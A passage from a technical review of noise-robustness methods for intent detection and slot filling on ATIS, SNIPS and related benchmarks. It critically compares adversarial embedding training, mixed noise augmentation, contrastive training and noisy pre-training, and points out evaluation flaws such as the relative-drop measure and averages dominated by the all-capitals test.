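| BERT-base | 96.0 → 96.0 | 88.6 → 88.7 | 96.7 → 96.9 | 92.6 → 93.0 |
| BERT-large | 96.0 → 95.9 | 88.2 → 88.8 | 96.8 → 97.3 | 93.0 → 93.2 |

Adversarial training raises the attention model's clean slot F1 by 1.4 points on ATIS and 4.0 on SNIPS. Unbalanced training gives about half of that improvement. The BERT models' clean scores change by between −0.2 and +0.6 points, and most of these differences are too small to mean much. DistilBERT's loss of 0.1 points in exact match on SNIPS is one utterance out of 700. BERT-base's gain of 0.2 points in slot F1 on SNIPS also depends on the baseline, since Chen and colleagues' joint BERT model had already scored 97.0 without a defence.

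The paper's text gives gains as percentages of the undefended score, so the attention model's rise of 8.3 points in exact match on SNIPS appears as 10.9%. One of these percentages, a 3.3% gain in ATIS intent accuracy, doesn't match the results table, where accuracy rises from 95.1 to 96.7, a gain of 1.6 points or 1.7%. The 3.3% may have come from the defended model's error rate, which is also 3.3%.

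### Why a defence can raise clean scores

For a small ε, the loss on the perturbed embeddings is roughly the clean loss plus ε × ‖g‖. Training on both is therefore close to minimising

2 × clean loss + ε × ‖g‖.

The second term penalises the model for reacting sharply to small changes in its input. This is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting accidental details of its training data. The LSTM models can easily memorise such details because they start from random embeddings and go through the small ATIS training set 80 times.

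Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) introduced embedding perturbations for this purpose in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. On film reviews, a variant that also learns from unlabelled text lowered their classifier's error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. They point out that random noise is a much weaker regulariser, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the gradient. For example, a ten-word utterance with 64 numbers per word has 640 dimensions. A random vector of length ε then typically has a component of only about ε/√640, or 4% of ε, along the gradient, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

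Pre-training on large amounts of text probably provides much of the same benefit, since a pre-trained model has already learned to treat similar words similarly. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which uses several gradient steps, raised BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, but raised the stronger RoBERTa-large only from 88.5 to 88.8. For slot filling, *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a single-step attack as one of nine augmentations. Training with this attack raised clean F1 by 0.9 points for an LSTM model but by 0.2 for one with BERT embeddings.

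Strong models also have less room to improve, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern. On SNIPS, balanced training removes 39% of the attention model's shortfall from a perfect slot F1, compared with 6% of BERT-base's. Part of the difference may come from the training set-up. For the BERT models, Cao and colleagues reduced ε to 0.008 and added the perturbation to the final layer, after the encoder has processed the utterance. The classifiers on top learn to tolerate slightly shifted vectors, but the encoder never receives a perturbed input.

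*Noise-BERT* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2024) seems to be an exception. Removing a similar gradient step from its BERT-based slot filler lowered clean F1 from 96.2 to 91.5. But the reduced model scored well below simpler systems in the same comparison that had never used the step, so the drop probably has more to do with how the parts of that system depend on each other than with the step itself.

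How much a defence appears to help also depends on how well the researchers trained the undefended model. Kim, Roh and Kim (2019), in *Data Augmentation by Data Noising for Open-vocabulary Slots in Spoken Language Understanding*, got a slot F1 of 95.9 on ATIS from an undefended LSTM model. The attention model reached only 95.3 with balanced adversarial training, although Kim and colleagues trained on 500 more utterances. Better tuning or a little more data might have improved the ATIS score as much as the defence did.

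The method adds no computation when the model answers a request, but a single gradient step roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and several steps multiply it further. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper from a recent reasoning contest, reports the same score, 57.53, for FreeLB and for a loss that takes less compute and keeps the model's outputs consistent. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model.

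### Misspelled slot words and context words

To test robustness, Cao and colleagues made three altered versions of each test set. They added, changed or deleted letters in one slot word per utterance in the first, one context word (a word outside the slots) in the second, and one of each in the third. The table gives slot F1 before and after balanced training for the attention model and BERT-base.

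| Test set | LSTM, ATIS | LSTM, SNIPS | BERT, ATIS | BERT, SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.9 → 95.3 | 89.7 → 93.7 | 96.0 → 96.0 | 96.7 → 96.9 |
| Slot word | 82.9 → 93.5 | 77.6 → 84.7 | 81.9 → 82.6 | 90.8 → 91.7 |
| Context word | 83.4 → 85.1 | 72.1 → 78.3 | 79.0 → 80.8 | 80.6 → 81.2 |
| Both | 77.2 → 77.1 | 62.5 → 67.9 | 67.3 → 70.1 | 72.8 → 73.1 |

On SNIPS, the attention model gains between 5.4 and 7.1 points on misspelled text. It also gains 4.0 points on clean text, so more than half of the gain on misspelled text could come from the model being better overall rather than more robust to misspellings. BERT-base gains less than a point on each of the SNIPS sets and up to 2.8 points on ATIS.

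The largest gain, 10.6 points for the attention model on misspelled slot words in ATIS, is hard to interpret because it falls to −0.1 when a context word is misspelled as well. A model that has learned to cope with misspelled slot words should also do better on this combined set. The max-pooling model, which differs only in how it summarises the utterance for the intent, gains 9.4 points on slot words and 8.0 on the combined set. Chance probably plays a large part in such a big difference between similar models, but Cao and colleagues don't report how scores vary between training runs or between random choices of misspelling. The combined set also contradicts their claim that both forms of adversarial training beat the undefended models on every type of noise, since the undefended attention model scores 77.2 there, compared with 75.8 for the unbalanced version and 77.1 for the balanced one.

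On ATIS, misspellings hurt BERT more than they hurt the much smaller LSTM models. Undefended BERT-base scores 2.1 points above the attention model on clean text but falls below it on all three altered sets, by almost 10 points on the combined one. The character embeddings may help the LSTM, whereas BERT splits a misspelled word into pieces it has rarely seen together.

### The trouble with relative drop

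Cao and colleagues summarise robustness by the relative drop:

relative drop = (clean score − mean perturbed score) / clean score.

A smaller drop looks better, but the measure can rank two models the wrong way round. Here is the attention model's intent accuracy on ATIS:

| Training | Clean | Slot word | Context word | Both | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.1 | 90.7 | 94.7 | 89.3 | 3.72% |
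| Unbalanced | 95.6 | 91.3 | 95.4 | 91.7 | 2.93% |
| Balanced | 96.7 | 92.6 | 96.0 | 92.4 | 3.13% |

The balanced model is more accurate than the unbalanced one on the clean set and on all three noisy sets, but it has a larger drop because its clean score is 1.1 points higher while its mean score on the noisy sets is only 0.9 points higher. The same thing happens with slots on SNIPS, where unbalanced training raises the attention model's score on every noisy set, but its relative drop grows from 21.15% to 21.48%.

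When a defence raises a model's score on clean text, it must raise the score on perturbed text by at least the same proportion, or the drop will increase.

The relative drop can also improve when a defence only makes the model worse. If a defence lowered the clean score from 95 to 90 and left the perturbed score at 80, the relative drop would fall from 15.8% to 11.1%. Clean cost and robustness gain avoid this problem because they compare the defended and undefended models on the same inputs. In this example, the clean cost would be 5 points and the robustness gain would be 0.

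### From perturbed vectors to real words

A perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word. Miyato and colleagues concluded from this that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary" and proposed it only as regularisation. Cao and colleagues use much the same perturbation but present it as a way to handle spelling errors and changes of wording.

The perturbation is much smaller than the typical distance between two words. After rescaling, each of the 64 numbers in an ATIS word embedding has a variance of 1, so two random words are typically about √(2 × 64) ≈ 11 apart. The perturbation moves the entire utterance by 0.08, less than a hundredth of that distance. A misspelling such as "pitsburgh" changes some of the character embeddings only slightly, but the model has no embedding for the misspelled word and presumably uses the one for unknown words, which may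 be much farther from "pittsburgh" than any perturbation used in adversarial training.

Any protection against real changes therefore probably comes indirectly, from the model relying less on the exact identity of each word. Results for words that never occur in the training data are consistent with this. On SNIPS, where such words make up 5.8% of the test set, balanced training raises the attention model's tag accuracy on them from 77.2% to 84.8%. On ATIS, it rises from 31.4% to 51.0%, but the published percentages imply only about 51 such words, so the number of correct tags rises only from about 16 to 26. The attention model's intent accuracy also improves on rare intents, from 87.9% to 93.2% on ATIS utterances that aren't plain flight requests.

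Adversarial training on word embeddings may not protect against every kind of text change. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares several forms of adversarial training for models that score texts, including projected gradient descent, which builds up a perturbation over several gradient steps. Training with projected gradient descent did not reliably help against attacks that insert extra content. Training against word swaps improved robustness to word swaps, and clean performance often held steady or rose. In slot filling, the closest equivalent of inserted content is a filler such as "if you can", and fillers caused the largest drops in the NATURE benchmark. Cao and colleagues cite inserted and substituted words as motivation, but their noisy test sets contain only misspellings.

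### Open-vocabulary slots

A vector that matches no known word is a realistic training input for open-vocabulary slots, such as song titles and restaurant names, because these can contain almost any words. In "add the song don't drink the water to my playlist", the words of the title suggest something to drink, and only the surrounding carrier phrase shows that they are a title.

Kim and colleagues used this idea in 2019. During training they added random noise to the embeddings of slot words and left the carrier phrase unchanged, so that their LSTM model would learn to recognise a slot from its surroundings. Slot F1 on clean text rose from 89.7 to 92.6 on SNIPS and from 72.6 to 74.6 on MIT-Restaurant, a dataset of restaurant queries. On ATIS, which has few open-vocabulary slots, it fell from 95.9 to 95.8.

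Yan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Decoupling for Recognizing Open-Vocabulary Slots*, replaced the random noise with a perturbation along the gradient, and applied it only to words in open-vocabulary slots. Training gives equal weight to the clean and perturbed losses. They report slot F1 on SNIPS separately for the two kinds of slot:

| Training | All slots | Open-vocabulary slots | Other slots |
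|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended LSTM | 89.0 | 71.8 | 94.5 |
| Random noise | 92.5 | 82.4 | 95.5 |
| Gradient perturbation | 94.6 | 86.1 | 97.1 |

Reporting the two groups separately shows something overall slot F1 can't: the gain on open-vocabulary slots doesn't come at the expense of the other slots, which improve by 2.6 points. Within the open-vocabulary group, random noise raises the average by 10.6 points but lowers F1 on restaurant names by 7.6, whereas the gradient perturbation raises F1 on restaurant names by 9.6. Random noise would therefore be a worse choice for an assistant that mainly books tables, despite its higher overall score.

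Where the perturbation is applied also matters. Applying it to all slot words instead of only the open-vocabulary ones lowers F1 on open-vocabulary slots from 86.1 to 84.4. Adding it after the LSTM layer instead of to the embeddings lowers F1 to 82.9. This last result suggests that Cao and colleagues might have got better results with BERT by perturbing its input instead of its final layer.

Yan and colleagues also report a gain with BERT, from 93.3 to 95.9 in overall slot F1 on SNIPS. But their undefended BERT is weak, and even the defended version scores below Chen and colleagues' undefended joint model, although that model also learned from the intent labels. As with the LSTM models on ATIS, the method may mostly have compensated for a weak baseline. Neither Yan and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues altered the test text, so their experiments measure how well models handle new slot values,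 not misspellings or paraphrases.

### Contrastive adversarial training for intents

Contrastive adversarial training combines embedding perturbations with a relative of logit pairing. Pan, Hang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*, developed it for text classification, including intents. They perturb the model's whole table of word embeddings, so that every occurrence of a word shifts in the same way, and then train on

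loss = (1 − λ)/2 × (clean loss + perturbed loss) + λ × contrastive loss.

The contrastive loss pulls the vector for an utterance towards the vector for its perturbed copy and pushes it away from the vectors for all other utterances in the batch. Logit pairing has no term that pushes different utterances apart.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on three intent datasets: CLINC (150 intents across ten domains), BANKING (77 intents in customer queries to a bank) and HWU (64 intents for a home assistant). They tested on each full test set and on a difficult subset of it, containing the utterances that share the fewest words with the training examples for their intent.

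| Intent accuracy | CLINC | BANKING | HWU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, undefended | 97.4 | 93.9 | 92.4 | 94.6 |
| Full set, contrastive adversarial | 98.0 | 95.0 | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| Difficult subset, undefended | 91.1 | 83.8 | 89.5 | 88.1 |
| Difficult subset, adversarial only | 90.8 | 85.8 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Difficult subset, contrastive adversarial | 92.1 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 90.1 |

On the difficult subsets, adversarial training alone adds 0.7 points on average, and the contrastive loss adds another 1.3. On CLINC, adversarial training alone lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, or about two of the 750 utterances. With both methods, the model needs about half of the training data to match the undefended model's mean accuracy on the full sets.

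On most measures, these gains are larger than those Cao and colleagues obtained with BERT, even though RoBERTa-large is a strong pre-trained model. BANKING in particular leaves more room for improvement than ATIS or SNIPS because it has many closely related intents. The comparison also somewhat favours the defended model, because Pan and colleagues searched over 120 combinations of settings that the undefended model does not have.

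The difficult subsets contain real utterances with unusual wording, which makes them a more natural test than random misspellings. But they are selected from the clean test data, so the results show an improvement in clean accuracy and do not measure any gain in robustness to altered text. The results also do not carry over directly to slot filling, because the contrastive loss compares one vector per utterance and so does not teach the model where a slot begins or ends. Pan and colleagues leave word-level versions to future work.

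## Augmentation with seven kinds of everyday noise

In 2021, Sengupta and colleagues trained BERT on text altered with all seven kinds of noise, from misspellings to paraphrases, instead of on perturbed embeddings. On altered text, their best mixture raised intent scores by about 11 points on average and slot F1 by about 15, and no score on clean text fell by more than 1.2 points. But most of the slot gain comes from one test, in which all the letters are capitals.

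### The altered test sets and their controls

Annotators wrote the test sets for abbreviations, synonyms, morphological variants and paraphrases. They changed only the carrier phrase and skipped an utterance if they could not find a plausible change, so each set has about 100 to 240 utterances. Data specialists then checked a quarter of each set and judged at least 95% of that sample realistic.

The all-capitals and misspelling sets were generated automatically from the complete test sets. The misspellings come from a public collection of real human errors and affect 15% of the words, including some inside slots. The punctuation set exists only for ATIS, because the SNIPS training data already contains punctuation. On ATIS, BERT could tag a full stop after "Pittsburgh" as part of the city's name.

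Each altered set has a control set, which holds the clean versions of the same utterances. Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, an earlier workshop version of the study, give separate scores for the control sets. Undefended BERT had a slot F1 of 95.6 on the full ATIS test set, 86.6 on the utterances with synonyms, and 89.0 on the clean versions of those utterances. The synonyms therefore lowered F1 by 2.4 points. The other 6.6 points of the gap between the full test set and the altered set arose because the annotators happened to alter harder utterances.

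In the later version, the clean score is the average over all the control sets, so an utterance that several annotators altered in different ways counts several times. Repeating the comparison also requires rebuilding the control sets, because the public release, Amazon Science's *Real World Noise Benchmarks for Natural Language Understanding*, lists only the altered files.

### Noise for the training data

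Programs generated the noise because having people write it for thousands of training utterances would have been too expensive. The last column gives the noise rate that Sengupta and colleagues settled on for each kind.

| Noise | Source of the training examples | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | A list of common abbreviations, and rules such as dropping vowels ("ppl") | 15% |
| Casing | Whole words in capitals | 50% |
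| Misspelling | Random typing errors | 20% |
| Morphological variant | An in-house database of 120,000 word pairs | 10% |
| Synonym | WordNet, a database of word meanings | 10% |
| Paraphrase | Back-translation through Chinese | 15% |

Of the typing errors, 43% replace a letter, 33% insert one, 18% delete one and 6% swap two adjacent letters, following frequencies measured in real text. New letters come from neighbouring keys, so "flights" might become "flithts". For synonyms and morphological variants, a language model selects the candidate that makes the sentence most fluent.

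The training noise and the test noise have different origins, so a model can't do well just by learning the patterns one program produces, as was partly possible with the weather and alarm assistant. But the programs miss much of what people write. The SNIPS training data contained 74% of the abbreviations that annotators used in the test set, while the ATIS training data contained only 40%, because the annotators used travel shorthand such as "tix" for "tickets".

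### Training on one kind of noise

Sengupta and colleagues first trained a separate model on each kind of noise and tested each model on every kind. The table shows slot F1 on SNIPS, leaving out the all-capitals test for now.

| Trained on | Clean | Abbreviation | Misspelling | Morphological | Paraphrase | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 97.0 | 88.1 | 91.2 | 96.5 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
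| Abbreviations | 96.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 97.4 | 95.2 | 96.1 |
| Misspellings | 96.6 | 91.3 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 95.9 |
| Morphological variants | 96.8 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| Paraphrases | 94.3 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 96.0 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| Synonyms | 96.7 | 87.5 | 91.2 | 97.2 | 94.2 | 95.5 |

Some robustness transfers from one kind of noise to another. Training on misspellings raises slot F1 on abbreviations by 3.2 points, and training on abbreviations raises it on misspellings by 1.5 points, plausibly because both kinds of noise make BERT split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

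Training on word-level and phrase-level noise helped slot filling much less. Training on synonyms lowered slot F1 on synonyms by 0.8 points, and training on paraphrases, which had flawed slot labels, lowered it on every test set. Undefended BERT already scored about 95 or more on these tests, so there was little room for improvement.

Transfer looks much stronger for ATIS intents. Training on synonyms raised intent accuracy on paraphrases from 77.8% to 91.0%, almost matching the 91.4% from training on paraphrases. BERT probably learns from ATIS to rely on single words. "Flight" nearly always signals a request for flights, while "plane" signals a question about the type of aircraft, so the model assigns the wrong intent to a request for "planes to Boston". Training on either synonyms or paraphrases breaks this link. SNIPS has fewer such shortcuts because its carrier phrases contain 842 different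 words, compared with 430 in ATIS.

Back-translation also helps with punctuation, for a more mundane reason: translation programs often add punctuation marks of their own.

### Uniform and tuned mixtures

A deployed assistant has to cope with every kind of noise at once, so Sengupta and colleagues combined the augmented data into two mixtures. The uniform mixture gives each kind of noise the same share. The tuned mixture, which they call "best proportion", uses the rate that worked best for each kind, so it contains far more capitals than synonyms.

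The table gives each model's clean score, with the published average gain on altered text in parentheses. The rows for logit pairing and sub-word regularisation give the results Sengupta and colleagues got when they added these methods to mixed augmentation.

| Training | ATIS intent | ATIS slot F1 | SNIPS intent | SNIPS slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.9 | 94.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Uniform mixture | 97.3 (+6.1) | 94.5 (+12.6) | 98.6 (+11.5) | 96.4 (+11.6) |
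| Tuned mixture | 97.5 (+8.3) | 94.5 (+14.4) | 98.8 (+13.1) | 95.8 (+15.6) |
| Mixture + logit pairing | 97.0 (+5.9) | 94.2 (+11.9) | 98.9 (+13.1) | 95.8 (+14.8) |
| Mixture + sub-word regularisation | 97.3 (+7.7) | 93.8 (+13.7) | 99.2 (+13.2) | 95.2 (+14.5) |
| Mixture + both | 96.8 (+7.3) | 93.5 (+13.3) | 98.8 (+13.1) | 95.0 (+13.8) |

On clean data, the tuned mixture lowers the ATIS intent score by 0.4 points and does not lower the ATIS slot score. On SNIPS, it raises the intent score by 0.5 points but lowers slot F1 by 1.2.

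A loss of 1.2 points increases the shortfall from a perfect slot F1 by 40%, from 3.0 to 4.2 points. The effect on whole requests could be larger. If a SNIPS utterance has two or three slots and the errors are independent, exact match accuracy would fall by roughly 2 to 4 points. Sengupta and colleagues report only intent accuracy and slot F1, so the actual loss in exact match is unknown.

### How one test distorts the average

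Undefended BERT gets a slot F1 of just 5.0 on SNIPS when the text is all in capitals. Its vocabulary contains few fully capitalised words, so it splits "WOULD" into "W", "O", "U" and "LD" and processes the text almost letter by letter. Training on capitals recovers most of the lost F1. Because the published average weights every kind of noise equally, this one gain outweighs everything else in the average.

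| Slot F1 on SNIPS | Undefended | Capitals only | Uniform mixture | Tuned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.0 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| All capitals | 5.0 | 90.2 | 67.1 | 90.4 |
| Abbreviation | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.3 | 95.7 |
| Misspelling | 91.2 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 94.6 |
| Morphological variant | 96.5 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 96.6 |
| Paraphrase | 94.9 | 93.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Synonym | 96.3 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
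| Mean of the six altered sets | 78.7 | 92.8 | 90.3 | 94.5 |
| Mean without all capitals | 93.4 | 93.3 | 95.0 | 95.3 |

The tuned mixture raises slot F1 by about 16 points on average across the six altered sets, but by only about 2 without the all-capitals test. Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from abbreviations and misspellings, while slot F1 on synonyms falls by 1.3 points. Excluding the all-capitals test also shrinks the average gain for SNIPS intents, from 13 points to 0.6.

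The problem is even clearer with the model trained only on capitals. Its average slot gain of 14 points is almost as high as the tuned mixture's, but it does no better than the undefended model on five of the seven kinds of noise.

On ATIS, the all-capitals test also accounts for most of the slot gain, but less than half of the intent gain. Without that test, the tuned mixture still raises intent accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

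Leaving out the all-capitals test also changes which mixture looks better. On the remaining SNIPS sets, the uniform mixture improves slot F1 by 1.6 points and the tuned one by 1.9, but the uniform mixture loses only 0.6 points on clean data, compared with 1.2 for the tuned one. Most of the tuned mixture's advantage came from handling capitals better. On ATIS, it still leads by about 1 point for intents and 0.5 for slots.

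Capitals still matter because some people type with caps lock on, but the average should weight them by how often that happens. If all-capitals requests made up 2% of the altered traffic instead of a sixth, and the other five kinds shared the rest equally, the tuned mixture's average slot gain on SNIPS would be about 3.6 points.

### A cheaper remedy for capitals

The sharp drop in performance on text in capitals also depends on the version of BERT. Sengupta and colleagues chose the cased version, which treats "Boston" and "BOSTON" as different strings. Chen and colleagues had used the uncased version for their joint model, which converts all text to lower case first, so an utterance in capitals becomes identical to its ordinary form and is no harder to label.

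Lowercasing can be expensive where capitals carry information. Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, measured this for named-entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations in text. They tested on news text in its original form and in lower case:

| Training and preprocessing | F1, original casing | F1, lower case |
|---|---|---|
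| Original casing | 92.5 | 34.5 |
| Lowercase everything | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Train on original and lowercased copies | 91.7 | 89.3 |
| Restore capitals by program before tagging | 82.9 | 82.9 |

Lowercasing all text reduced clean accuracy by 3.1 points, while training on both original and lowercased text reduced it by 0.8 and performed equally well on lowercased text. Capital letters are a strong clue to names in news text, so augmentation is clearly the better choice there.

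For slot filling on ATIS and SNIPS, by contrast, there is no sign that lowercasing greatly reduces accuracy. ATIS is mostly in lower case already, so there is little information to lose. On the full test sets, Chen and colleagues' uncased model had a slot F1 of 96.1 on ATIS and 97.0 on SNIPS, compared with 95.6 and 96.3 for the cased model in the workshop version. The two teams trained their models differently, so these results don't prove that lowercasing does no harm. An uncased model would probably have been a better baseline for these two datasets. The remaining reason to use augmentation would then be the gain of about 2 points on SNIPS slots and the larger gains on ATIS.

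### Synonyms and paraphrases

The gains on ATIS intents come mainly from synonyms and paraphrases. These are the scores before and after training on the tuned mixture:

| Test set | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ATIS, synonyms | 76.8 → 91.7 | about 90.5 → 90.5 |
| ATIS, paraphrases | 77.8 → 91.4 | 89.8 → 89.4 |
| SNIPS, synonyms | 98.5 → 98.8 | 96.3 → 95.0 |
| SNIPS, paraphrases | 98.5 → 99.2 | 94.9 → 94.8 |

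On ATIS, the mixture raises intent accuracy by 14 to 15 points, but slot F1 stays level or falls slightly on both datasets. An average over the two tasks would hide this difference. An average over all kinds of noise would also hide it, because the large slot gains on capitals, abbreviations and misspellings offset the small losses here.

Even the gain in intents is less certain than it looks. The workshop version tested the same type of model on sets of ATIS synonyms and paraphrases, and its undefended scores were very different:

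| ATIS intent accuracy | Undefended | Trained on the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, workshop version | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| Synonyms, later version | 76.8 | 90.5 |
| Paraphrases, workshop version | 90.9 | 90.5 |
| Paraphrases, later version | 77.8 | 91.4 |

The trained models score 90% to 91% in every row. From the workshop version to the later one, the undefended model's score rises by 19 points on synonyms and falls by 13 on paraphrases. Training on paraphrases therefore gained nothing in the workshop version but almost 14 points in the later one, although the trained model was about equally accurate in both.

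Sengupta and colleagues may have revised the test sets in between. The undefended model may also vary a great deal from one training run to the next. If it learns in only some runs that "plane" means an aircraft type, that one association could change the results on dozens of the 200 or so utterances, and an average over three runs would still vary widely. Training on added punctuation raised intent accuracy to 85.6% on synonyms and 87.5% on paraphrases, which fits this explanation because punctuation has nothing to do with either.

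If so, augmentation's main benefit here is consistency. It reliably brings the model to about 90%, while an undefended model reaches that level only in some runs, by luck. That consistency would still be valuable in a product, but the size of the gain would depend on which undefended runs were used for comparison. Scores for the individual runs would settle the question, but neither version reports them.

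### Sub-word regularisation and logit pairing

Since many errors start with the way BERT splits words, Sengupta and colleagues also tried varying the splits. BERT normally splits a word the same way every time. Sub-word regularisation, a technique from machine translation, splits it differently at random during training, so that "flight" might sometimes become "fl" and "ight". This is meant to teach the model to handle unusual pieces without using any altered text.

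On its own, the technique lowered clean slot F1 on SNIPS from 97.0 to 93.9. It also lowered the score on every altered set except misspellings, where it gained 1 point. Splitting ordinary words into strange pieces is evidently a poor substitute for real spelling errors. Random splitting may also make tagging harder because it changes the pieces the model uses to predict each slot label.

Combining sub-word regularisation with mixed augmentation improved results on some intents, raising accuracy on ATIS abbreviations from 89.2% to 91.6%. But it lowered clean slot F1 by another 0.7 points on ATIS and 0.6 on SNIPS, and its average slot gains were smaller than those of the tuned mixture alone.

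Logit pairing between each utterance and its altered copy did not help much either. On SNIPS it left the average intent gain at 13.1 points and reduced the average slot gain from 15.6 to 14.8. The comparison on ATIS is less clear because the paper describes pairing as an addition to the tuned mixture, but the paired model's intent accuracy on capitals is 89.2%, close to the uniform mixture's 89.5% and far from the tuned mixture's 98.3%. The published row for pairing therefore probably comes from the uniform mixture. Compared with the uniform mixture alone, pairing lowers the average gains by 0.2 points for intents and 0.7 for slots.

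Pairing had greatly reduced clean scores in the weather and alarm assistant, but that loss also mostly disappeared here. On SNIPS, adding pairing to the tuned mixture changed neither clean score by more than 0.1 points, and on ATIS the loss was 0.3 points relative to the uniform mixture. A pre-trained encoder may explain part of the difference, but the earlier experiment also used the stricter exact match score.

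### Choosing the noise rates, and training time

According to the appendix, Sengupta and colleagues chose whichever noise rates gave "the best trade-off between performance on the control and treatment sets". Elsewhere in their work, "control" and "treatment" are the names of the clean and altered test sets, which suggests that they chose the rates for single kinds of noise on test data. This conflicts with the main text, which mentions a validation set for tuning the proportions of the mixture. They tried four or five rates for most kinds of noise.

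Choosing on test data would make a defence's perturbed score look higher and its loss of clean accuracy look smaller, since the criterion favours both. This can't explain a gain of 85 points on capitals, but it could matter for differences of about a point on sets of 100 to 240 utterances, where sampling error is considerable anyway. The uniform mixture depends less on such choices, which is another reason to take its results seriously.

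The defences also differ in the time they need for training. These are the times in minutes for 30 passes through the training data, plus a run on one small test set:

| Training | ATIS | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13 | 23 |
| Uniform mixture | 22 | 37 |
| Tuned mixture | 57 | 102 |
| Tuned mixture + sub-word regularisation | 65 | 110 |
| Tuned mixture + logit pairing | 125 | 186 |
| Tuned mixture + both | 207 | 227 |

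Training with the tuned mixture takes more than four times as long as ordinary training, and adding logit pairing roughly doubles that time. Even the slowest combination finishes in under four hours on a single graphics processor, so time alone would rarely rule out a defence for datasets of this size. But pairing brings no measurable benefit, and the uniform mixture achieves most of the tuned mixture's gain on noise other than capitals in well under half the time.

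### From English to other languages

Augmentation must be repeated for every new task, whereas a model pre-trained once on noisy text could in principle serve them all. Krone and colleagues tested this by pre-training BERT for another 9,500 steps on text with 5% of its words misspelled. Slot F1 on misspelled utterances went from 87.0 to 86.8 on ATIS and from 91.2 to 91.9 on SNIPS. Augmenting each task's own training data instead raised it to 94.3 and 95.3.

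A year later, an overlapping team gained more from pre-training in a harder setting. In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) trained the multilingual model XLM-R on English requests only, then tested it on English and on translations into languages such as German and Hindi. They altered the test sets by replacing up to four words per utterance, inside and outside slots, with errors that Wikipedia editors had corrected.

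They tried the English mixed augmentation from the earlier study, which made the ATIS training set about 3.5 times larger and the SNIPS training set about 5.5 times larger. They also continued XLM-R's pre-training on Wikipedia sentences before and after correction, using a contrastive loss that pairs the two versions. The table gives average scores on the altered test sets.

| Training | ATIS intent | ATIS slot F1 | SNIPS intent | SNIPS slot F1 |
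|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.7 | 62.3 | 90.5 | 61.6 |
| English augmentation | 91.3 | 74.6 | 91.6 | 66.4 |
| Contrastive pre-training | 93.8 | 67.5 | 93.8 | 67.7 |
| Both | 94.6 | 80.7 | 94.5 | 70.2 |

The two methods complement each other here, unlike the additions to mixed augmentation in the English study. Using both raises slot F1 on altered text by 18.4 points on ATIS and 8.6 on SNIPS, and on clean text by 12.6 and 6.4 points.

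About 70% of the slot gain on altered text therefore appears on clean text too. Much of it comes from fixing an error that has little to do with noise. After training only in English, XLM-R often tagged carrier words in other languages as slots. It did so 208 times on the unaltered German test set without the defences and 19 times with them. Cooper Stickland and colleagues conclude that their method mostly improves the model's general representation of language. As with the small LSTM models under adversarial training, the defence had room to raise the clean score because the model started out weak.

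## Augmentation and noisy pre-training tested on human-written noise

Most of the test noise discussed so far came from programs, or from annotators who changed only the carrier phrase. In 2023, Liu and colleagues (not the team that built LAUG) introduced Noise-SF, a slot-filling test set whose noise comes mostly from crowd workers and also affects slot values. They used it to compare nine kinds of augmentation. With an LSTM encoder, none lowered the score on clean text. With BERT, the best defence against typos lowered the score by 0.2 points on clean text and by slightly more on requests that people had rephrased.

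Two papers by overlapping teams added pre-training on noisy text. *PSSAT* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used tweets to generate more natural training sentences. Zhao and colleagues trained Noise-BERT to restore hidden slot values and recognise altered sentences. Both papers report better results than simple augmentation, but comparing the three papers casts doubt on much of that advantage.

### Five kinds of noise

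The noisy utterances come from RADDLE, a benchmark for dialogue systems. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *RADDLE*, wanted to test natural variation in language, as opposed to inputs designed to fool a particular model. Crowd workers who follow a template, they argue, produce unnaturally tidy requests. They therefore collected messier versions of dialogues about attractions, hotels, restaurants and trains. Here is one request from Noise-SF in all its versions:

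| Kind | Utterance |
|---|---|
| Clean | i am looking for a museum to visit |
| Typos | i'm loking for a musem to visit |
| Speech | i am looking four a museum two visit it |
| Simplification | please recommend a museum |
| Paraphrase | can you recommend a nice museum nearby |
| Verbosity | i really enjoy visiting museums where ever i go … i am hoping there is one nearby |

The typos also include informal abbreviations such as "plz" and "addr". The speech errors imitate the mistakes of speech recognition software.

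Five annotators labelled the slots in the noisy text, and a manual check found 98% of the final labels correct. The training set has 56,119 clean utterances and 14 slot types. The test set has 861 clean utterances, each with a noisy version for every kind of noise, although the paper elsewhere gives 800 per kind. Each request appears in both clean and noisy form, so the difference in score measures the effect of the noise without separate control sets. The test also avoids the bias in the weather and alarm experiment, because nobody selected the noisy versions for making a model fail.

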